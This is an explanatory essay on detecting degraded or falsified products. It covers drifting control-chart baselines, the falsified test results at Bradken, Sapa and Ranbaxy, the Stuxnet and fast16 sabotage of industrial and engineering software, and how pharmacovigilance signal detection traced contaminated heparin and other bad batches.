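Control-chart software can automatically recalculate the average as new results arrive, which helps when the first estimate came from a short history. But if the process is slowly getting worse, the definition of normal gets worse with it. Dudley and Michelson (2026), in *Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now*, an article from the statistics-software company JMP, compare this to a thermostat that resets its target temperature after every reading. The room could warm by a degree a day without the air conditioning ever starting.

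Suppose the tablets lose 0.01 SDs of strength per batch, and the plant calculates its average from the latest 50 batches. That average lags behind the process by about 25 batches, so the newest result is typically only a quarter of an SD below it, however far the process has moved. After a year, the tablets have lost two SDs, or 2 mg, and still look normal against the plant's recent average. If the plant had kept its original average, a CUSUM chart with the common setting would have raised an alarm within about five months.

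Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, studied charts that recalculate their limits only when recent results look safe. They simulated 6,000 charts for each combination of settings, starting from 50 sound results. When the process then shifted by half a standard deviation, more than 60% of the Shewhart charts in one setting included shifted results in their limits before giving an alarm, because the safety rule was too lenient to exclude a change of that size.

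The 2019 simulation recalculated limits after every sample and included a case where staff could not tell true alarms from false ones. In that case, a Shewhart chart that started with 200 sound samples gave an alarm on 1.7% of the samples from a process that had shifted by half an SD. The figure was 2.8% when staff could identify true alarms and remove the bad results from the baseline. The CUSUM chart gave alarms far more often, and its rate fell proportionally less, from 13% to 12%, when staff could not identify true alarms.

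But recalculation can sometimes help. In the 2022 study, charts that started from only 50 results often became better at detecting small shifts when they updated, even with some shifted data, because the gain in precision from the extra results outweighed the bias. The study also tested its updating rule on 340 measurements of the torque on engine bolts at PACCAR, a truck manufacturer. Torque rose shortly after the 200th measurement. A chart with cautious settings, which never updated, gave an alarm at the 255th, while one that updated more readily did so at about the 220th. With 500 or more sound results to start from, the advantage mostly disappeared, and the study recommends leaving the baseline alone.

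For a plant worried about sabotage, that recommendation matters more than the exception. The plant may have to update the limits for a new production line at first. Once it has a few hundred results from batches that people have checked thoroughly, it can freeze the baseline and change it only for a documented reason, such as a new machine. It should also store the baseline where the software that runs the process cannot change it.

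A fixed baseline also makes the yearly review of each product more useful. The average of 200 batches is uncertain by about 0.07 SDs. Against a baseline of 500 batches, a shift of a quarter of an SD that lasted all year would be about three times the combined uncertainty, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Comparing with last year's average would help much less in detecting a slow decline, since last year's tablets may already have been weaker. The specification is also a fixed reference, and it will eventually stop any drift in a property it covers. But its limits are usually wide, and in this example the average tablet could lose almost 5 mg before it failed.

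### Charts against deliberate tampering

The discussion so far treats the shift as if nobody chose its size. Research on tampering usually starts from the machinery and its signals. *GLHAD* (2023) considers production lines with several stages, where interference at one stage may become visible only at the end. In a car plant, for example, an attack on a machining step could change the dimensions of a part and spoil the finished product. Its method models how a disturbance travels from stage to stage, to detect the attack and locate the stage where it began. A chart of the finished product alone could reveal that something had changed, but staff would still have to work out which stage was responsible.

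*A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) simulated a method closer to an ordinary control chart. It applied a CUSUM to the gap between a system's measured behaviour and a physical model's predictions, and the CUSUM detected tampered signals. When the false control signals were small, the controller corrected for them and they did no harm. This is encouraging, because some attempts at subtle interference would fail without anyone noticing them. But the study simulated a single control loop, where a good physical model supplies a precise prediction at every moment. A tablet plant with one strength result per batch has much less information for detecting tampering.

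Neither study measures how many batches an ordinary quality-control chart would need to reveal tampering on a working production line. The delays in the table come from theory about shifts of a fixed size, and a saboteur who knew about the chart might not make that kind of shift. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that against an adversary who adapts to the chart, the average delay can grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, instead of its logarithm. But such a change has to be tiny compared with the normal variation. Where that variation is itself small and harmless, as with the tablets' strength, a hidden adversary can't do much damage through that property. The plant's best protection is to keep the variation small in the properties that matter most to patients, and to chart all of them.

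All of these calculations depend on the readings being true. If a person or a piece of software enters figures close to 100 mg regardless of what the tablets contain, the chart will show no problem for as long as the false entries continue.

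## Falsified test results and tampered machines

Two American metal suppliers used altered test results to sell parts, one for 32 years and the other for 19. At both companies, laboratory tests identified bad metal, but someone changed the failing results before customers saw them.

### Steel castings for submarines

Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, casts high-strength steel for the hulls of US Navy submarines. The Navy sets minimum values for strength and toughness so that the steel will survive events such as a collision. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, falsified results for steel that had failed the tests. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), she did this over 32 years for more than 240 productions of steel, about half the castings the foundry made for the Navy.

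Because half the castings had falsified results, a buyer who picked five at random would have had a 97% chance of including at least one such casting, and a repeat test on it would probably have failed. The deception could last only while customers accepted the foundry's certificates.

The falsification ended in May 2017, when a laboratory employee discovered altered test cards and other discrepancies in the records. The employee was the metallurgist in training to succeed Thomas, according to *Feds*, an Associated Press report (Johnson, 2020). Court filings contain no evidence that Bradken's managers knew before then. The company told the Navy what the employee had found, but then suggested that the discrepancies were not fraud. It later admitted that these statements had hindered the Navy's investigation (Department of Justice, *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act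 allegations*, 2020).

Nobody has alleged that a submarine part failed because of the steel, according to The Hill's *Supplier delivered bad steel to Navy for subs, say court documents*. That is only mildly reassuring, because a hull's toughness is tested when something hits it, which never happens to most hulls. By early 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million, including the cost of 50,000 hours of engineering work, assessing the parts and the risk to 30 submarines. It will have to monitor some of the parts from now on.

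The judge who sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison called the fraud "a crime of pride and ego" by someone who claimed to know better than the people who set the standards. If the judge was right, an investigator looking for someone getting rich from the fraud would not have found Thomas.

### Aluminium for rockets

Sapa Profiles, in Portland, Oregon, made aluminium extrusions, which are long parts formed by pushing metal through a shaped opening. Its laboratory stretched a sample from each lot until it broke, and recorded how much force the metal could take and how far it stretched. If a lot failed, the company was supposed to retest or scrap it. The company admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), which describes two overlapping schemes.

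From at least 1996 until about 2006, the manager of one of the company's smaller plants and other employees changed by hand about 2,019 results that went to more than 200 customers. From about 2002 until September 2015, Dennis Balius, who became supervisor of the main testing laboratory, led technicians in altering at least 4,126 results in the company's computer system, for about 251 customers. The true number is higher, because data for some of the period are missing and the laboratory also broke the testing rules in other ways. The company made roughly $1.8 million in profit on the affected orders. The two supervisors received about $220,000 in bonuses that depended partly on production.

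Outside testing did not stop Sapa staff from falsifying results, because the laboratory sent its report to the plant rather than directly to the customer. In spring 2002, two consecutive lots for a government contractor failed, and Sapa told the contractor. Sapa then made a third lot and had an outside laboratory test four samples, all of which failed. Plant staff altered the laboratory's report, and the contractor received a certificate with passing results. Metal from that lot ended up with the US Missile Defense Agency.

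NASA lost two satellites on Taurus XL rockets, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011. Both times, the shell that protects the satellite during the climb failed to separate. The shell opens when an explosive charge breaks an aluminium joint. In its first inquiry into the Glory launch, NASA found that one side rail had not fully fractured, but could not find the root cause. Vice's *NASA Says $700 Million in Rocket Failures Caused by Fraudster Company* reports that NASA's launch engineers later traced the problem to the aluminium in the joint, and that their own tests of the parts revealed the false certificates.

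In April 2013 NASA's inspector general sent Sapa a subpoena. The company first supplied black-and-white scans of its test forms, in which the alterations were hard to see. In 2014 investigators asked for the originals. The plant manager was colour-blind, but Sapa's lawyers noticed that some of the figures were in a different colour of ink.

The computer alterations left no such sign. Balius did not mention them when the company's lawyers asked questions, and they continued during the investigation of the handwritten alterations until the lawyers and the quality department found them in summer 2015. Metal from one March 2007 order failed NASA's tests, although its certificate shows a pass. Nobody has been able to recover the original computer data, so nobody can tell whether someone altered the result.

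Sapa has admitted the falsification but disputes that it caused the crashes, and no court has decided the question. NASA concluded that the aluminium caused both failures and puts the loss at more than $700 million. Its director for launch services said the agency "is not able to retest every single component" and so pays suppliers to test and certify some of them.

### Medicines with invented data

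Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest drugmaker and sold generic medicines in more than 150 countries. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) draws on more than 1,000 confidential company documents and on interviews with staff and regulators. In 2004, WHO inspectors found identical results for different patients in tests that a contractor had run on Ranbaxy's AIDS medicines. Real measurements vary, even between two batches from the same machine, so identical results are a sign that someone has copied or made up the data. An executive in Ranbaxy's US office grew suspicious for much the same reason when blood-level curves for the company's drugs exactly matched those for the brand-name versions.

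Rajinder Kumar, the head of research, asked an engineer named Dinesh Thakur to compare the company's real data with what it had told regulators. Thakur's team found that the company had fully and accurately tested eight of 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. In late 2004 Kumar told a committee of the board that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had partly fabricated data, and proposed taking the compromised drugs off the market. The board did not back the plan, and Kumar resigned within two days.

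In December 2004 FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib and found nothing wrong. Thakur left the company the following April, and in August wrote to regulators in several countries under a false name. When nobody answered, he wrote to the head of the FDA, and an official replied. The FDA found Thakur credible and sent inspectors back to Paonta Sahib in February 2006.

The inspectors found that staff routinely threw away raw data and had not investigated patients' complaints. The chambers for stability testing, which shows how a medicine ages, were full of samples without logbooks to identify them. They also took samples of an acne drug, Sotret, which turned out to degrade long before its expiry date. Ranbaxy blamed the FDA's test method. Years later it admitted that it had carried out some stability tests weeks or months after the dates it reported, according to Skadden's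 *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013).

The plant is unlikely to have fallen into disorder in the 14 months between the two inspections. The main difference was that the inspectors now knew where to look. They found the problems even though the FDA had given Ranbaxy almost three months' notice and, according to a warning from Thakur, senior managers were at the plants producing documents for the visit.

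The FDA was slow to act on what it had learned. Its *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a warning letter in June 2006, an import alert covering two plants in September 2008, and, in February 2009, the Application Integrity Policy, which made the company prove that its data were honest. The alert covered 30 products. By Eban's count, the FDA had approved 11 of them after Thakur first contacted the agency.

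Part of the difficulty was that a false record does not prove that a medicine is bad. When the FDA announced the 2009 measure, it said it had no evidence that the plant's drugs failed their specifications (FDA 2009). Eban objects that the agency's own tests of Sotret had shown otherwise, and seems to be right about that drug. In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to felony charges and agreed to pay $500 million, of which $350 million settled civil claims (HHS-OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013)). Pharmafile reported that the adulterated drugs Ranbaxy admitted to distributing included batches of an epilepsy medicine, an antibiotic and Sotret from 2005 and 2006.

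Eban thinks the effect on patients will probably never be known. Thakur's son had once run a high fever for three days on Ranbaxy's version of an antibiotic, and recovered within a day of switching to the brand-name drug. That could have been a coincidence, and Thakur had thought little of it until he heard about the false data.

### Whistleblowers

People inside these companies could see the fraud long before any customer could, but their warnings often failed to stop it. Around 2006, the manager of Sapa's smaller plant told an employee to keep Balius, who was visiting for an audit, away from a certain filing cabinet. Curious, the employee looked inside, found years of altered forms and told Balius, who was already altering results in the main laboratory. A few months later the employee told the quality-assurance manager, who answered that the company's new software would soon make handwritten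 changes impossible. It did, but by then results were being altered on the computers instead.

In July 2014 a laboratory technician emailed the manager of the main plant about an instruction "to fake tests, pass failing material and enter fake data". The plant manager passed the complaint to the same quality-assurance manager, and the alterations continued for another year. When Sapa's lawyers interviewed the plant manager that year, the email did not come up.

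These warnings failed because they went to people who were taking part or had reason to ignore them. Kumar's presentation to the Ranbaxy board failed for much the same reason. Thakur's warning eventually worked because it reached an agency that could inspect the plant and take samples. It also had to be specific. Eban judges that Thakur's first letter, written in deliberately broken English, was not detailed or authoritative enough for anyone to act on.

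Under US law, a whistleblower who reports fraud against the government can receive up to a third of the money it recovers. Thakur received more than $48 million. But he learned about the reward only in 2007, almost two years after first writing to the FDA, so it can't have been why he came forward. The lawyer and legal standing that came with pursuing it may have helped him to continue. In the meantime, he was out of steady work and paid for a guard outside the family home.

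Insiders don't reliably report fraud. Balius supervised more than 20 technicians over the years, and the admitted facts mention only one who complained to a manager. If each person who knows about a fraud has a small chance of reporting it each year, it will be reported sooner, on average, when more people know. After the scandal, Sapa installed equipment to automate its strength tests. This makes it harder for a technician to change a result, but it also leaves fewer technicians to notice if the equipment or its software is wrong, and a fully automated laboratory might have nobody to report a problem.

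### Stuxnet and fast16

Software tampering has also misled people who relied on machines. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. According to the security blog HackingPassion, the worm drove the centrifuges past their mechanical limits while the monitoring software received false information, so the operators saw normal readings as the machines broke.

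Researchers know what Stuxnet could do because they analyzed its code. The scale of the damage is less certain, since Iran has not published a full account. Journalists and security experts widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. An antivirus company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. In November 2005, its creators had set up the servers that controlled it, so they may have had more than four years to prepare and carry out the attack.

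The staff at Natanz could see that centrifuges were breaking. A second program, fast16, tampered with calculations, so the only symptom would have been a disappointing or misleading answer. The security company SentinelOne's report *fast16* (April 2026) dates the program's main parts to the summer of 2005. The program could spread between Windows computers on a network. When it found certain engineering software, it introduced small, systematic errors into the results.

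The code itself establishes that much, but the purpose of the errors took longer to work out. SentinelOne named three possible targets, all programs that engineers used to simulate things such as car crashes, buildings and the flow of water. Soon afterwards, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* suggested that the program might make materials look stronger than they were, so that real parts would break early. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* reported that the program acted only on simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material was as dense as uranium becomes inside an imploding nuclear weapon. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Symantec's researchers said the false figures showed too little pressure in the uranium core. Engineers might then have given up on a design that would have worked.

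Symantec's explanation is much better supported than the earlier one, which Reversemode clearly labelled as a guess. But specialists who had the code initially reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its purpose. An engineer who saw only the wrong answers would have had far less evidence.

Researchers can still only infer who made fast16 and what it achieved. Zero Day names Iran as the likely target. The program's name also appears in US National Security Agency (NSA) material that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017, on a list of software that the agency's hackers might find on other people's computers. The advice beside it was "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the NSA knew about the program and did not want its staff to interfere with it, but does not show that the NSA wrote it. Botcrawl's *Fast16 Malware Targeted Microsoft Windows Engineering Software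 Before Stuxnet* cautions that the technical evidence does not prove who built the program or where it was used. Symantec found code tailored to up to ten versions of the target software, which suggests that the makers kept up with a real target over time. No public evidence shows that fast16 delayed a weapon.

SentinelOne's researchers found fast16, a sabotage program, by chance while trying to trace the earliest advanced Windows malware that contained a particular scripting language. An old file led them to it. Someone had uploaded that file almost ten years earlier to VirusTotal, a public service that runs files through many antivirus programs. Only one of those programs flags it as malicious, and with limited confidence.

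### Why a second computer may repeat the error

An engineer who doubts a calculation will often run it again on another computer. According to SentinelOne, a check on a separate system would have exposed fast16, but the program spread through a facility so that the computers there would produce equivalent errors. Repeating the calculation on another infected computer would therefore seem to confirm the wrong result.

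Bayes' rule shows how little such agreement is worth:

odds of tampering after the check = odds before × (chance of agreement if someone has tampered ÷ chance of agreement if nobody has)

Suppose an engineer checks a result by comparing the answers from two computers, and the odds of tampering are 1 to 99 before the check. If both computers are on the infected network, their answers will match whether or not someone has tampered with them, so a match leaves the odds at 1 to 99. If the second computer has never been connected to that network and has a clean copy of the software, tampering would almost always make the answers differ. If the chance of a match despite tampering is 1 in 1,000, a match cuts the odds to about 1 to 99,000. The two checks look the same to the engineer, so the first might make the engineer more confident in a false result even though it provides no evidence.

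This is a common-mode failure, in which several checks fail at once because they depend on the same thing. It can happen without malware. If a technician calibrates two balances with the same faulty weight, both will give the same wrong reading. At Sapa, the company's own laboratory and the outside one depended on the same plant manager to pass on their results.

A useful second check therefore needs its own instrument and software, and a separate way to get its results to the person who decides. At Natanz, a speed sensor wired to a separate display could have shown a different speed from the control room's readings. For a simulation, the check might be a physical experiment, or the same calculation run in a different program on a computer that has never shared a network or a memory stick with the first.

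### What ended each deception

The dates below run from the earliest known start of each deception. For the two computer programs, that start may be well before they affected anything.

| Case | Earliest known start | First known alarm | What raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradken | 1985 | 2017 (32 years) | A successor who read the old test cards |
| Sapa | 1996 | About 2006 inside the company (10 years); 2013 outside it (17 years) | An employee's curiosity; then two lost satellites |
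| Ranbaxy | About 2000 | 2004 (4 years) | WHO inspectors who saw identical results |
| Stuxnet | 2005 | 2010 (under 5 years) | Computers that kept restarting |
| fast16 | 2005 | 2026 (almost 21 years) | Researchers who were looking for something else |

Retests gave strong evidence against both Sapa's aluminium and Ranbaxy's acne drug, but only after a failure or a tip pointed to what to test. Routine retests by outsiders could have started either investigation years earlier. Independent road tests led to the investigation of Volkswagen's diesel cars in this way.

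Failure in use was a slow and expensive way to detect falsified test results. NASA lost a second satellite to the same fault two years after the first, and another two years passed before the subpoena. This kind of detection also works only for products that soon have to perform, such as a rocket joint, whereas a submarine casting may never have to.

The two metal frauds also had long-serving supervisors. Thomas falsified results for 32 years, and Sapa's plant manager ran the smaller plant from 1986 to 2009. In both companies, the alterations were plain to the first person from outside the routine who opened the files. Companies could find such alterations sooner by requiring supervisors to hand over their raw records to someone else every few years. Software that runs a laboratory doesn't retire as a supervisor does, so a company would have to schedule this handover.

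Luck played a part in most of these discoveries. Sapa's lawyers might have taken much longer to spot the handwritten changes if the plant manager had always used black ink, and a project on the history of a scripting language led to the discovery of fast16. Deceptions that no such luck has exposed are missing from the table, and may well last longer.

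## Reports of harm: how pharmacovigilance finds a bad batch

When a faulty medicine gets past the tests and the paperwork, illness among the people who take it may still reveal the problem, but only if somebody notices the illness, suspects the medicine and reports it. This works best when the harm is sudden and unusual. Contaminated heparin caused harm of this kind in 2007 and 2008, yet the contaminant had been in the supply for about a year and a half before anyone recognised a reaction.

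### Heparin

Heparin stops blood from clotting, and dialysis clinics use it to keep blood flowing through their machines. Manufacturers make it from pig intestines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, traced the supply chain in *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010). Small workshops in Chinese villages did the first processing, and dealers mixed the output of many workshops into larger lots. Baxter and APP each sold about half of the finished heparin in the United States.

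Somewhere in this chain, someone added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a chemically altered form of a cheap substance that people take for arthritis. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, heparin costs nearly 100 times as much to produce as OSCS, and the two are so alike that the standard tests did not detect the OSCS. FDA officials believe the motive was profit, but they never found the source. Chinese officials refused to let them conduct a criminal investigation and denied that the contamination had happened in China.

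Companies that tested their stored samples in 2008 found contaminated material dating back to May 2006. GAO mentions a later complaint about contaminated heparin that a supplier made and distributed in late 2006 and 2007, so some of the material may have reached patients fairly soon. Nobody seems to have connected any reactions from that time with the drug. The early doses of OSCS may have been too low, since FDA investigators believe that Chinese producers added more over time.

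The first recognised reactions began on 19 November 2007 at a children's hospital in Missouri. Within minutes of starting dialysis, children developed swollen faces, racing hearts and low blood pressure. The FDA heard about reactions in dialysis patients on 4 January 2008, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did three days later. Investigators initially suspected a medical device.

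CDC then asked kidney specialists across the country for similar cases. According to CDC's *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (2008), a dialysis supply company reported on 9 January that it had received about 50 such complaints from six states in the previous two weeks. A second supply company had known of reactions since 10 December. Evidence of a national problem had therefore existed for weeks in separate companies' files. CDC told the FDA of a possible link to Baxter's heparin on 9 January, two days after it first heard of the reactions.

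Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January. Four days later another patient reacted to heparin from one of those lots, and CDC found signs that clinics and distributors had been slow to remove the recalled heparin. As reports continued to arrive, Baxter wanted to recall nearly all its heparin. The FDA asked it to wait until APP could supply almost the whole country, because a shortage might also have killed people. Baxter announced the wider recall on 29 February. Scientists identified OSCS on 17 March.

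The alarm about the heparin came about seven weeks after the first recognised reaction. If patients had been receiving contaminated heparin since late 2006, the problem went undetected for more than a year. Identifying the cause took another ten weeks, even with the FDA, university laboratories and a drug company all working on it.

### How CDC confirmed the link

To check its suspicion, CDC ran a case-control study comparing 21 dialysis clinics that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 affected clinics used Baxter heparin, but only one of the other 23 did.

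According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, investigators identified 152 reactions in 113 patients from 13 states. Dialysis patients reacted an average of five minutes after receiving heparin. About half had low blood pressure and about half had nausea, but hives, which many people would expect in an allergic reaction, were rare or absent. In 98.5% of the cases with lot information, investigators found contaminated heparin at the clinic. None of the 113 patients died.

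The comparison was so clear partly because only one of the two big suppliers had sold the contaminated drug. If both had, affected and unaffected clinics would have looked much more alike, and investigators would have had to compare individual lots.

By March 2008 at least ten countries, including the United States, had found OSCS in their heparin, but only the United States and Germany had seen a rise in reported reactions. Researchers told GAO that the type of heparin and how it was given probably mattered. American doctors often inject a large dose quickly into a vein, whereas European doctors mostly use a different form, injected under the skin. Countries also differ in how they collect reports. The other countries, at least eight of them, might have gone on using contaminated heparin for much longer if patients elsewhere had not reacted.

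The number of deaths is much less certain than the link between the heparin and the reactions. In 2008, NEJM Clinician reported that CDC had identified 81 deaths linked to Baxter's multidose vials. GAO later found that the FDA could not tie any individual death to the contaminant. The FDA had examined 94 death reports and judged heparin a probable cause in three, but it did not know whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin. Only 13 of the 94 reports gave a lot number. Many of the patients were also so ill that they could have died anyway.

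The 81 deaths therefore followed treatment with a suspect product, but OSCS may not have caused all of them. The true toll could be lower, or higher if doctors attributed some deaths to the patient's disease. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, think it likely that millions of US patients received contaminated heparin, which would mean that the recognised reactions were a tiny fraction of the exposures.

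### How reports become a warning

US companies must send the FDA the reports of harm they receive. Doctors, nurses and patients may report drug reactions to the company or the agency, but they don't have to. The FDA's database received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026). The WHO's global database, VigiBase, has more than 35 million reports from at least 130 countries. *Peripheral Neuropathy Associated With Proteasome Inhibitors and Immunomodulatory Drugs*, a study that used VigiBase, lists the contents of a report, including the patient's age and sex, the medicine and its dates, and the reaction.

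Staff translate each description of a reaction into a standard term from a medical dictionary called MedDRA, so that computers can count the reactions. This can split the evidence of a single problem across several terms. Pinheiro, Candore and colleagues (2017) point out in *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* that a contaminant that causes severe allergic reactions might produce reports of swelling, a slow heartbeat and anaphylaxis. Reports of each might rise too little to cause an alarm, although the combined rise would be conspicuous.

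Report counts mean little by themselves. A popular drug attracts many reports, and the database does not record how many people took it without trouble. Analysts therefore compare a drug's reports with everyone else's, which is called disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database contains 200,000 reports, divided like this:

| | Severe allergic reaction | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
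| The drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 988 | 198,612 | 199,600 |
| Whole database | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

Severe allergic reactions make up 0.5% of all reports in the database. If the drug were typical, 2 of its 400 reports would describe such reactions. The database contains 12 for this drug, six times the expected number.

The proportional reporting ratio is a slightly different comparison. It divides the reaction's share of the drug's reports (12/400, or 3%) by its share of all other drugs' reports (988/199,600, or about 0.5%). The ratio here is 6.1.

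Both ratios are unreliable when the numbers are small. If a single report arrives where analysts expected 0.1, the observed count is ten times the expected one, but one report could easily be a coincidence. The information component, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses on VigiBase, reduces this problem by adding a half to both counts:

information component = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

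A score of zero means the count is as expected, and each extra point means a doubling. For 12 reports against 2 expected, the score is log₂(12.5/2.5), or about 2.3. For the single report against 0.1 expected, it is 1.3, even though its plain ratio was larger.

Analysts also calculate a 95% interval around the result, and usually treat a combination of drug and reaction as a signal if the lower end of that interval is above zero. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* gives this rule and a similar one for the odds ratio that European regulators use. The second rule also requires at least three reports. In the example, the lower end is about 1.4 for the 12 reports, which is a clear signal, and about −2.5 for the single report, which is not a signal.

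A signal means that a reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. This is a reason to look more closely, since the cause might be a harmful drug, patients who were already ill, or recent newspaper coverage.

### Why a bad batch disappears in the totals

Disproportionality analysis was designed to find a drug's side effects, which occur whichever batch a patient receives. It is much worse at finding a fault in one batch of an old drug with a known side effect. For example, an injection might have collected 10,000 reports over the years, including 500 of allergic reactions. The expected number is 200, so the ratio is 2.5, and doctors already know about the risk. The drug normally receives about two reports of allergic reactions a month.

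A contaminated batch then produces 12 reports in one month. The total rises to 512 and the ratio goes from 2.5 to 2.56, which nobody would notice. But the month's count is six times the usual number. If reports arrived independently at a steady rate, a count that high would happen by chance less than once in 500,000 months.

Batch numbers would make the problem even easier to see. In early 2023, dialysis patients at four hospitals in north-eastern Italy developed bloodstream infections with a rare bacterium. *A urokinase-associated outbreak of Ralstonia mannitolilytica bloodstream infections in haemodialysis patients* traced them to one batch of urokinase, a drug that clears blocked catheters. Of the 59 catheter patients who were treated while the hospitals were using that batch, 20 became infected, compared with none of the 119 who received no urokinase. Patients with 11 or more treatments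 were also about six times as likely to be infected as those with fewer, so the link is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Investigators could make that comparison because they had hospital records. National databases seldom contain as much detail. If batch numbers were as rare in the example's 12 reports as in the heparin death reports, fewer than two would identify the batch. The analyst would also need to know how many doses came from each batch, since a larger batch leads to more reports. Usually only the manufacturer has those figures.

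Batch numbers help analysts find a fault only if the batches differ in quality. A lasting change in a plant's process settings could make every batch slightly worse, so none would stand out. Analysts would then have to compare the product with its own past record or with another company's version.

The alternative is to count reports over time. For heparin, the FDA received reports of 176 adverse events that took place in February 2008, compared with 13 in February 2007 and 7 in February 2009. That peak is easy to see in hindsight without a sophisticated method. But the same data also had a misleading peak, an apparent 77 events in January 2007, long before the crisis. In 59 of those reports the event's date was 1 January, which the database enters by default when a reporter gives only the year.

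### Searching for bad medicines

Juhlin, Karimi and colleagues (2015) tried to find bad medicines automatically in these databases. In *Using VigiBase to Identify Substandard Medicines*, they picked 78 terms that might point to a faulty product, such as "drug ineffective" and "product quality issue". Their algorithm looked for a product that had unusually many of these reports in one country and year, compared with the same product in other places and years. This comparison allows for drugs that often fail even when they are well made.

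The researchers then asked the national drug-safety centres of six countries to assess 147 of the clusters that the algorithm had found. The centres reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Confirmed bad product | 8 |
| Possible bad product | 12 |
| Unlikely to be a bad product | 51 |
| Confirmed not to be a bad product | 19 |
| Too little information to decide | 57 |

The eight confirmed clusters included a counterfeit anti-anxiety drug, a typhoid vaccine that might have been too weak, and tablets that failed a dissolution test. One concerned Ranbaxy's version of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, which contained glass particles. But Juhlin and colleagues warn that news of the product's recall may have prompted the reports the algorithm picked up.

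About half of the 70 false alarms concerned drugs that often fail to work, especially in advanced cancer. Others came from patients who had switched brands, or from company programmes that encouraged reporting. Some of these explanations could conceal a real defect. Two of the confirmed clusters were for levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, in the UK. The concern began as a question about switching between brands, but further analysis found manufacturing problems with one brand.

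The 57 undecided clusters matter more than the hit rate. Bad products accounted for about 5% of the clusters if none of the undecided clusters or the 12 possible cases involved one, and 52% if all of them did. The centres could not narrow this range because reports lacked batch numbers or even product names, and by then it was often too late to contact the reporter or obtain a sample.

The study also could not measure how many bad medicines the algorithm missed. An earlier phase of the work had found several known cases that the algorithm would not have detected. In some of them, a contaminant had caused an unexpected effect, and the algorithm would count such a report only if the reporter had separately recorded that the response was unexpected. The algorithm was therefore better suited to finding weak medicines than contaminated ones.

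A drug company's safety department later searched VigiBase using 24 terms, a different statistical method and reports up to the end of 2014. The search produced 2,506 hits. A closer look at five medicines from a single company found 23 potential bad products, and official warnings to doctors supported one finding, about a faulty skin patch for dementia. The search also picked up a contraceptive pill and an asthma drug that the earlier study had confirmed. This overlap offers some reassurance about the method, but it isn't independent evidence because both searches used the same database.

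Pinheiro and colleagues instead looked for sudden increases in reports of harm, whether or not anyone had questioned the product's quality. Their algorithm used the previous six months of reports in EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, to forecast the next month's count for each combination of drug and reaction. It raised an alert if the actual count exceeded the forecast's upper limit and reached a minimum of three or five reports. For reactions with hardly any earlier reports, it applied only the minimum.

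The researchers tested this on 13 past problems that had been discovered after people were exposed. The algorithm detected eight, including all five quality defects, one of which was the German heparin contamination. The test deliberately left out terms that mention product quality, so a regulator could in principle detect a bad product from patients' injuries even if no doctor had suspected a manufacturing fault.

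The best version also produced many false alarms. Only 1.29% of its alerts for these drugs, or about one in 78, matched the known problem. The share would probably be smaller across all medicines, since most have no hidden defect. Some of the other alerts may have pointed to real problems that nobody had confirmed, but a reviewer would still have to investigate dozens of alerts to find one known to be genuine.

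The test does not show that the algorithm would have raised the alarm sooner than doctors did. An alert counted as correct if it came between a year before regulators logged the problem and six months after. Since the forecast uses only the latest six months of data, a slow rise in harm would raise the forecast too, much as a slow decline in quality lowers the baseline of a control chart that keeps updating it. Pinheiro and colleagues acknowledge that a vaccine that had lost potency might produce reports over a long period instead of in a sudden peak.

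### Gentamicin in horses

A second well-dated case involves an antibiotic for horses. *Increase of Adverse Events After Intravenous Injection of Gentamicin in Horses* (Stammwitz, Honnens and colleagues, 2021) describes it mostly from the perspective of CP-Pharma, the German company that sold the drug and employed three of the four authors.

In the three years before November 2015, CP-Pharma received no reports of harm from its gentamicin injection. In November and December it received five, covering 33 horses that had trembled, sweated or shown signs of colic during or just after the injection. Three of the reports, covering 22 of the horses, arrived on the same day, and the company recalled the batch immediately.

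It then found nothing wrong. The finished product met its specification, extra tests also found no problems, and the maker of the active ingredient said it had not changed its process. Another company had used the same batch of ingredient without receiving any complaints. With the regulators' agreement, CP-Pharma started selling new batches in March 2016. The first four led to no reports, but the fifth and sixth did in the autumn, and the company stopped selling the drug in November.

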